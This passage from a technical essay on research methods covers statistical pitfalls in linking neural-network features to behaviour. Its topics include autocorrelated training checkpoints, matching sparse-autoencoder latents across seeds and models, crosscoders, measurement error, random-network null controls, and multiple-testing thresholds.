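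(1/n)·(1 + 2Σₖ(r₁r₂)ᵏ) = (1/n)·(1 + r₁r₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since n independent observations would give 1/n, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. For 154 checkpoints with r₁ and r₂ both equal to 0.95, it gives

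154 × (1 − 0.9025)/(1 + 0.9025) = 7.9

To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.16 with 154 independent observations, but 0.71 with eight. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help. At twice the frequency, neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of √0.95 = 0.975, and the 308 checkpoints are still equivalent to only 7.9 independent observations. As with families, if the feature varies independently from one checkpoint to the next, the effective number of observations isn't reduced, even if the behaviour drifts slowly.

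The formula fails if either series has a trend. The correlation of 0.81 that came from the training step alone would exceed even the stricter threshold of 0.71, so researchers have to remove trends first. The formula also assumes equally spaced checkpoints, but the first 11 Pythia checkpoints cover less than 0.4% of training. Even for stationary series, corrections of this kind can be unreliable when there are few observations. Granger and colleagues tried a common one, Newey–West standard errors, on series with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values. With 100 observations, it reduced the false positive rate only to 31%.

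### Removing the trend

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint, so the regression becomes

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + b(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + error

The intercept a absorbs any steady trend. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing reduced the false positive rate for random walks from 76% to 8%. It worked less well for random walks with added measurement noise, where false positives remained about twice as common as they should be.

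Differencing removes slow changes, which may contain the real relationship, and keeps the noise. Suppose a feature rises steadily by 1 over a run of 154 checkpoints, and each measurement has an error of 0.02. The average change between checkpoints is 0.0065, but the error in each change is 0.028. Differencing also misses the link between a feature and a skill that depends on it but appears several checkpoints later, unless researchers test for delays. Granger and Newbold recommended analysing both levels and changes, and warned against treating differencing as a universal solution.

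Differencing, like Felsenstein's independent contrasts, is vulnerable to jumps. If the feature and the score are unrelated except that both jump by ten standard deviations between the same two checkpoints, their 153 differences have a correlation of about 0.4 (p < 10⁻⁶).

Another option is to include the training step as a covariate:

yₜ = a + b·xₜ + c·t + error

This adjustment removes a straight-line trend, but learning curves usually bend. Two unrelated curves that both rise quickly and then level off will remain correlated because they still bend in the same way. Using the loss as the covariate follows the shape of training more closely, but it can remove the effect under study. A feature that improves grammar also improves word prediction, so part of its effect on grammar will show up in the loss. With either covariate, the remaining errors are usually autocorrelated.

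A permutation test that shuffles the checkpoints doesn't solve the problem either. In *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, Yuan and Shou (2024) explain that shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled series have weaker correlations than unrelated series that change smoothly. They propose shifting one series in time, which keeps its neighbouring values together. Their proof requires at least one of the series to be stationary, which rules out most raw training curves.

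### Comparing a run with other runs

Repeating the run with new seeds gives a much better comparison. If a feature and a behaviour are correlated only because both follow the usual course of training, the feature in run 1 should predict the behaviour in run 2 about as well as it predicts the behaviour in run 1. Afyouni and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to check their methods for brain scans. They compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of someone else's. An uncorrected test gave 40 significant correlations, and their correction for autocorrelation reduced this to three.

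For several runs with checkpoints at the same steps, one can fit

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + b·xᵢₜ + error

where aᵢ is an intercept for run i and cₜ an intercept for step t. The step intercepts remove the average learning curve, whatever its shape, so b depends only on how runs depart from it. A valid permutation test keeps each run's series intact and shuffles which feature series goes with which behaviour series. As before, three runs cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/6, but five can reach 1/120.

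This design treats each run as one observation, so 1,540 checkpoints from ten runs count as ten observations. It also discards whatever all the runs have in common. If a feature appears at the same step in every run, and a skill always appears just afterwards, this design cannot detect the connection.

### The timing of abrupt changes

Some features and skills appear suddenly, and researchers can ask whether they do so at the same time. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the onset of a change in a quantity f as the step t that maximises

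[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The onset is the point where the curve turns upward most sharply, judged over a window of Δ steps on each side. Using the onset reduces each series to one number, which avoids autocorrelation but leaves only one pair of onsets per run.

When many things change at once, the fact that two of them start together is only weak evidence that they are linked. Van der Wal and colleagues note that Pythia models start to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, and that other researchers have found at least four kinds of specialised attention head forming between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000. A skill that appears in this period will coincide with all of them. Several changes can happen together even when the loss curve is smooth. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, in which separating the loss by type of example revealed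 sudden improvements in particular skills that the overall curve had hidden.

The choice of what to track also matters. Tigges and colleagues studied circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues, the general mechanism stayed the same, but the neurons taking part changed considerably. A neuron's role in a mechanism can therefore shrink while the mechanism continues. Tracking one SAE latent is harder still, because researchers must first establish that it is the same latent at each checkpoint.

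With several runs, researchers could regress the skill's onset on the feature's onset. But onsets often vary little between seeds, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may be too sparse to show the differences. Researchers can learn more by deliberately shifting the feature's onset and checking whether the skill's onset shifts too.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known reported association of this kind. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in a model's loss from the 50th token to the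 500th.

This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The pattern held across many model sizes, but one-layer models showed neither the rise nor induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that seeing induction heads and in-context learning emerge together could be misleading. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, and both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test the link, they altered the architecture so that a head could match on the token before the one it attends to, which lets even a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so this result counts against that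 common cause, at least in small models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning, but they did not run the removal test on their largest models.

Later work has complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning. According to Biderman and colleagues, one study found that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. Other heads change roles too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that blocking the direct influence of first-layer heads on the output of small transformers reduced the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01%, although the same heads had helped to lower the loss earlier in training. A single slope for the whole run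 would average over such changes. The evidence for induction heads is therefore strongest around the time they form, as Olsson and colleagues said.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) suggests another way to shift the onset. In a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple that time. If a skill depends on the head, the skill's onset should shift by a similar amount, although a longer context may also affect the skill directly.

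### Syntactic attention and grammar

Chen and colleagues changed when syntactic attention structure emerges during BERT's training. This feature consists of attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers measured it by how often the best head for each relation put its greatest weight on the correct word. Their behaviour score was accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

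In all three of their ordinary runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly at about the same time, during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical accuracy began to rise shortly afterwards. They then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

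| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on the ordinary task | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since the models with rewarded attention had an even higher loss but normal grammar. When Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared, the improvement in grammar still came after it. They acknowledge that the penalty may act on something closely related to the structure they measured. Models without the structure also scored well above chance, so models must be able to learn some grammar without it.

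An association study across finished models would have missed all this. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical accuracy in the 25 MultiBERTs, though the R² they report, −317, cannot be a share of variance explained. One possible reason for the lack of correlation is that every finished model has enough syntactic attention. In the runs that rewarded syntactic attention, grammar began to improve before it had finished developing, which suggests that syntactic attention only needs to pass a threshold. Differences above the threshold would then have little effect, even if syntactic attention is necessary.

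### Class-selective neurons

A feature can also matter early in training and persist after it has stopped being useful. An example is the class-selective neurons that Saphra described, which respond strongly to one class of picture. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity. Lowering it improved one network's test accuracy by more than 2%, and in another network they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Raising it reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

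Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why such neurons form at all. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to the others. In a 50-layer network, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the early and middle layers, it then fell over the next few epochs. The sign of its correlation with accuracy can therefore depend on which checkpoints researchers include, because accuracy keeps improving while selectivity first rises and then falls.

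Penalising selectivity in these layers from the start of training lowered the network's accuracy for as long as the penalty remained. Introducing the same penalty after one to five epochs had little effect. Switching off the most selective neurons also did more harm early in training than later, though always less than switching off neurons at random. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in these layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training. In the final group of layers, however, selectivity remained high and the network still depended on it.

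## Measurement studies: whether two runs have the same feature

An association study can include a feature only if researchers can identify that feature in every model. This is straightforward when they define the feature by what it does, as Li and colleagues did for hierarchical heads. SAE latents have no such definition, and their order is arbitrary in each SAE, so researchers have to decide which latents correspond across SAEs, a step called feature matching.

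Two SAEs can differ because they started from different seeds or because they describe different models. If both describe the same model, every difference between them is measurement error. With several SAEs per model, the value of a feature according to SAE s of model i is

xᵢₛ = tᵢ + eᵢₛ

where tᵢ is the model's true value and eᵢₛ is the error that comes from the SAE. An association study is about tᵢ, but researchers with one SAE per model see only the sum.

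Features also have to be similar enough across runs to be matched, while still varying enough to correlate with differences in behaviour. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained with different seeds. It reports that their large-scale structure is very similar, and notes "some tension in desiring universality" while also hoping to detect meaningful differences between seeds.

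### Two SAEs on one model

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each latent. Matching two SAEs on the same model usually takes three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction d in one SAE and every direction d′ in the other, which is d·d′ / (‖d‖‖d′‖).
2. Pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
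3. Accept the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7.

In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within 0.04 of zero, so a similarity above 0.7 is not a coincidence. But the two directions may still be quite different, because at 0.7 one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched encoders and decoders separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Among nine such Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in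 any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no similar latent in the SAE it was compared with.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same partner. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

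Other studies report both higher and lower figures. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found 93.3% agreement between tiny SAEs with 15 latents, while *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found less than 4% agreement between large ones. All the figures in this table compare SAEs with different seeds on the same model and use a threshold of 0.7:

| Source | Latents | Matching rule | Share matched |
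|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | One to one | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | One to one, decoder | 91.8% |
| Same | 4,096 | One to one, decoder | 87.0% |
| Same | 32,768 | One to one, decoder | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | One to one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
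| Same | 131,000 | One to one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | 8 per activation dimension | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1% to 3.9% |

### Why the match rates differ

Much of the difference comes from the number of latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* used SAEs on a Gemini text-embedding model. As the SAEs grew, the share of latents with a match fell, but the number with a match rose from 470 to 17,856. The paper attributes this to larger SAEs keeping the common features and adding increasingly rare ones, which are less stable. In its larger SAEs, common features were indeed much more likely than rare ones to have a match in every SAE larger than their own. This complicates association studies. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models with different seeds disagree most about rare words, so the behaviours that vary most between runs may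 depend on the features that SAEs recover least reliably.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE, the shares of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criteria were 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. When the encoder and decoder only had to agree on a partner, with no minimum similarity, the shares rose to 67%, 80% and 83%. But latents paired this way can represent different things. One pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

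The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. Most of the SAEs above are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. Older SAEs instead penalise the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty). Gerasimov and colleagues found that less than 1% of latents were unstable with an L1 penalty, compared with about 10% for TopK, but the L1 version explained less of the variance in the model's activations (83% compared with 89%).

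The choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours seems to matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from one to the other, almost exactly the same latents had matches. This choice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 75% and less than 4%. Too little training data may plausibly explain the lowest figures, given the 2% that Ghosh and colleagues found with 5 million tokens.

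An average match rate can also be a poor guide to the latents that researchers care about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much a model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match under another seed. Among 50 random latents from the most affected models, only 19 to 27 would lack a match. A few enormous activations cause this by making a single direction account for most of the variance. A TopK SAE can build this direction from many different combinations of latents, and each seed leads to a different one.

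When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the match rate for the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Excluding from the ranking any latents that partly point along this direction worked about as well and required no retraining. Their result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing stable latents from GPT-2 did much more damage than removing unstable ones. The latents that build the dominant direction are only about 1% of the total, so a random sample contains few of them.

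### Separately trained models

Cosine similarity makes sense for comparing a base model with its fine-tunes, because they inherit its activation space, but it is meaningless for models trained from different starting weights, whose axes do not correspond. For these models, researchers run both on the same texts and correlate the activations of each latent in one model with those of each latent in the other. Models from different families also split text into different tokens, so researchers have to find positions where both models have processed exactly the same text.

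The best current evidence comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained a separate SAE on each of four small language models (from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families) and matched each latent with the one it correlated with most in another model's SAE. The median correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained with different seeds on one model. A typical matched pair shared only about 15 of the 50 text positions where each latent was most active.

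*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared the Gemini model with one from Nvidia, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with at least 0.5. Two unrelated models can therefore share thousands of features, but researchers who need a particular feature in every model may well not find it.

Neither comparison used models that differ only in their seed, which is the case that matters for controlled experiments. Such models would probably score between 0.44 and 0.77 on Ognev and colleagues' measure.

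### Crosscoders and other joint dictionaries

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of two models, A and B, and computes a single activation fⱼ for each latent. It then reconstructs each model's activations with separate decoder directions:

h_A ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ_A + constant, and h_B ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ_B + constant

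A latent that matters only to model A should have a decoder direction of almost zero length for model B. Researchers therefore classify latents by

R = ‖dⱼ_A‖ / (‖dⱼ_A‖ + ‖dⱼ_B‖)

which is near 1 for a latent specific to A, near 0 for one specific to B and near 0.5 for a shared one.

This classification can go wrong in either direction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and identified two ways in which shared features can look specific to one model. The L1 penalty can shrink a latent's direction to zero in the model where the latent is weaker but still present. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with one latent for the chat model and a combination of other latents for the base model.

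To detect both problems, they take a latent that supposedly exists only in the chat model and find the factor β by which to scale its contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. Most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model. Replacing the L1 penalty with a form of TopK largely solved the problem.

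Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the opposite bias. A latent that serves both models reduces two reconstruction errors, so training favours shared latents. They reserved some latents for each model, which on synthetic data recovered more of the features that only one model had but also produced more false positives. When they compared Llama and Qwen models, they found features for American exceptionalism in Llama and for Chinese government narratives in Qwen. But the researchers choose how many latents to reserve, so the number of exclusive latents is not a finding.

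*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also suggests that crosscoders overestimate sharing, because the directions of many supposedly shared latents had near-zero cosine similarity between the two models. This is weak evidence if the models had different starting weights, since even identical features would then point in unrelated directions.

A standard crosscoder also has a drawback for association studies because it computes fⱼ from both models together and so does not give each model its own x. Ognev and colleagues solved this by giving each model its own encoder and decoder around a common list of 32,768 latents. For half of training, a single model determines which latents are active, so the dictionary also works with one model at a time. The median correlation between models was 0.79, compared with 0.44 for separate SAEs.

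Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards latents in one model for reconstructing the activations of the others. In a smaller test, the median correlation was 0.87 with this reward and 0.70 without it. Agreement was also lower for the latents' effects on the output, where a score for each latent's effect had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly translates every model's activations into a common space and trains one SAE there. For the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, even when the SAE had not been trained on activations from one of them.

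### The cost of measurement error

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance between models that reflects true differences:

reliability = var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

Errors that are independent of everything else do not change the covariance between a feature and a behaviour score, but they do increase the variance of each. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

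If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the feature and 0.8 for the behaviour, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38. The number of runs needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to one over its square, so the study needs about 2.5 times as many. An 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 then requires about 50 runs instead of 20.

Matching errors can easily reduce reliability to about 0.5. Suppose matching picks the wrong latent in 30% of models, and the wrong latents' values have the same average and spread as the correct ones but are unrelated to the feature. These errors multiply the correlation by 0.7, as a reliability of 0.49 would.

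Researchers can estimate the reliability of a feature by training two SAEs on each model and correlating the two sets of measurements across models. Averaging the measurements from k SAEs per model raises a reliability of ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so three SAEs raise 0.5 to 0.75. In the example, the study would then need 1.7 times as many runs instead of 2.5. Adding SAEs is usually worthwhile because training one tends to cost far less than another run of a language model.

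The SAEs must have different seeds, or they may share errors. This can be a problem with public collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain some of the similarities others had found between them.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of x × reliability of y) gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it does not make the evidence stronger. The same calculation can also give a rough estimate of how much of a mismatch is due to the SAEs. If 0.77 is the reliability of each SAE in Ognev and colleagues' comparison, the correlation of 0.44 between families becomes 0.44 / 0.77 = 0.57, and most of the disagreement would then come from the models themselves.

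The formula requires independent errors. If researchers measure the feature and the behaviour on the same responses, an unusual batch of responses can affect both, and the observed correlation may be too high. In a search through thousands of features, the strongest associations tend to involve features that are easy to measure, not necessarily the most important ones.

### When matching works better in some families

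Random matching errors mostly hide real associations, but errors that are more common in one model family than another can create false ones. Suppose all 100 models in a survey have a certain feature, but matching finds it in 45 of the 50 models in family A and only 5 of the 50 in family B. The researchers record each missing match as a zero. If 80% of family A and 20% of family B show some behaviour, the totals are the same as in the earlier two-family example, and the correlation between the recorded feature and the behaviour is again 0.48. A feature that every model has cannot be associated with anything. The correlation appears because most of the zeros are in family B, where the behaviour is less common.

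Differences this large occur in practice. Delisle and Tan found that the 50 most important latents matched across SAE seeds at rates of 87% and 92% in two Gemma 2 models, but only about 6% in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B. A study that tracked the most important latents in all these models would measure them far better in the two Gemma models.

The choice of a reference model can have the same effect. If researchers take their list of features from a Llama model and look for them in other models, they will find more of them in other Llama models. A successful match then partly measures how closely a model is related to the reference. Even perfectly matched features have no common unit of activation across models. The typical size of activations in Ognev and colleagues' four models differed by up to three orders of magnitude, so a feature's raw average activation would reflect the model family more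 than the feature.

A feature may also seem to be missing because the researchers used too little text. Ognev and colleagues classified the latents in their joint dictionary by which models used them in 20,000 tokens of text, then repeated this with 100,000. Of the latents that only one model had seemed to use, 22% stayed in that category. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest were too rare to classify. By contrast, 92% of the latents that all four models had used stayed in that category.

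A simple check is to record whether matching succeeded for each model, and test this against family and behaviour like any other feature. Geneticists do something similar when they discard variants whose genotypes are missing more often in patients than in healthy people. If match rates differ only between families, comparing models within each family solves the problem. But if the training that produces a behaviour also moves the feature's direction too far to match, comparing within families doesn't help. Neither does excluding the unmatched models, because those are the models where the behaviour is most common.

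### Comparing the remedies

Researchers who know which concept they want to measure can train a simple classifier, called a fixed probe, in the same way and on the same labelled texts for every model. For example, the probe might distinguish French from other languages. It gives a value for every model, and its accuracy on new labelled texts shows whether it works equally well in all families.

Probes based on a few latents also seem to depend less on the SAE than matching does. Ghosh and colleagues found that single latents detected chosen concepts about equally well with 5 million and 500 million tokens of training, although only 2% of the latents matched. But a probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and it may detect information the model never uses.

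Measuring a whole subspace can help when individual latents are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues created synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered most of the other 80 reliably, but each latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because each seed divided the plane differently. Researchers could instead measure the total activity in the plane, which does not depend on how an SAE divides it. GPT-2's unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace under every seed. However, this subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, so total activity in it would be a poor measure of any particular concept. Researchers also need to align the subspaces of separately trained models before comparing them.

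Pooled dictionaries are well suited to searching through many features. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

In their work on different models, Ognev and colleagues kept their joint dictionary fixed and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. For Qwen3.5, whose architecture differs from those of the original four models, this method explained 97% as much variance as the model's own SAE. Researchers can therefore add models later without redefining the columns. But a dictionary built mostly from one family may describe that family best, so researchers should balance the pool of models and report the reconstruction error for each family.

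Whichever method they use, researchers should fix the matching rule, including the threshold and the treatment of missing matches, before they see the behaviour scores. Suppose each of 25 models has two plausible candidates for a feature, and the candidates' values are pure noise. If researchers pick the candidate with the higher value in models with above-average behaviour scores and the lower one in the rest, the expected correlation is 0.45, which gives p = 0.02. With three candidates per model, the expected correlation is 0.6. Researchers can unintentionally produce much the same effect if they resolve doubtful matches by asking which candidate "makes sense" when they already know how each model behaves.

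## Null experiments and simulations: false discoveries among thousands of features

Even if researchers match every feature correctly across models, a search through thousands of features will turn up some that correlate with a behaviour by chance. Researchers can learn how easily a method produces false findings by applying it to data with no real effect. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Activity in parts of its brain seemed to follow the task under a standard analysis of the time, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for their number.

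### Probes on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and computed the principal components of every layer. Some components correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

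The correlations are easier to rule out, since they would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's success can be real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the activations still carry information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" indicates the sentiment. Testing more sentences would only make such a result more statistically significant.

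The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, for example on the seed, the sample or the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, as with the sentiment probe.

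Correcting for many tests helps only with estimation error, and only with part of it. For mismatches like this one, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with B random networks of the same architecture. If the method does at least as well on b of them as on the trained network, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the last random layer still explained about 38%. The final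 layers of the trained model did clearly better than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Correcting for BERT's 12 layers requires p below 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks. Testing thousands of features separately would require too many random networks to be feasible. The comparison can also show only that training produced a feature, not that the feature varies with behaviour among trained models.

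### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

SAEs also give plausible results on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They scored the latents with a common automatic method, in which a language model describes when a latent is active and the score reflects the description's accuracy. In many settings the scores were similar to those for trained models.

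Other measures do differ between trained and random models. SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than SAEs on a random one in most of the *SAEBench* (2025) tests that use labelled data. However, ordinary probes were 84% accurate on the random model and 94% accurate on the trained one, so chance accuracy is too low a baseline.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each latent's direction move only slightly from its start. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones for interpretability (0.87 vs 0.90), probing with a few latents (0.69 vs 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 vs 0.72). Two SAEs with fixed random directions and different seeds would have almost no matching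 latents, so good scores on these tests are not evidence that a latent would reappear under another seed.

They also trained four types of SAE on synthetic data created from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. An association study that tests only the features found by an SAE may therefore miss most of the real ones.

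### Bonferroni and the genome-wide threshold

Suppose researchers test 16,384 features, the size of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, against one behaviour. If no feature is related to the behaviour, they can expect about 819 features (0.05 × 16,384) to have p < 0.05. Any one study may have far more or far fewer, because correlated features tend to pass or fail the test together.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below α by requiring

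p ≤ α/m

For α = 0.05 and m = 16,384, the threshold α/m is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. To pass, a feature needs a correlation with the behaviour of about 0.74 with 30 independent runs, or about 0.28 with 270.

The genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is also a Bonferroni correction. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace it to a 1996 proposal by Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas, made before the human genome was sequenced. They assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each and a separate test for each variant's two forms, which makes a million tests. Their gene count was far too high, but the threshold remained in use. The HapMap project, which catalogued common human variants, later estimated that each stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests, which gives a genome-wide threshold of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

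Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked the figure with a null experiment of their own. They took 2,989 British people from two control groups, randomly labelled half of them "cases", tested every variant and recorded the smallest p-values. They repeated this 10,000 times. In 5% of the repeats, at least one of the 359,491 variants had a p-value below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is the same cutoff that 227,838 independent tests would need. They then extrapolated to a complete set of variants and got a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

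The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would produce the same smallest p-values as the correlated tests. Geneticists often try to estimate it from the eigenvalues of the variants' correlation matrix, which is much faster than relabelling people thousands of times. Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried one such estimator and got 33,279, which was far too low. The method looks even less promising for features, because with 30 runs the correlation matrix of 16,384 features has at most 29 eigenvalues above zero, regardless of how many distinct features there are.

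A better estimate of the number of independent tests would not help much. If the 16,384 features were equivalent to only 5,000 independent tests, the correlation needed for significance with 30 runs would fall from 0.74 to 0.71.

### Hidden tests

Researchers usually make more comparisons than they report. They may examine 12 layers with three SAEs each, try four behaviours, and summarise each feature both by its average activation and by the share of prompts on which it is active. That makes 12 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 searches through 16,384 features, or 4.7 million tests. The Bonferroni threshold is then about 10⁻⁸, which in a study of 30 runs requires a correlation of 0.83. Trying different sets of prompts, or different thresholds for counting a feature as active, multiplies the number of tests again. Readers can't make this correction if a paper reports only the best layer and the most interesting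 behaviour.

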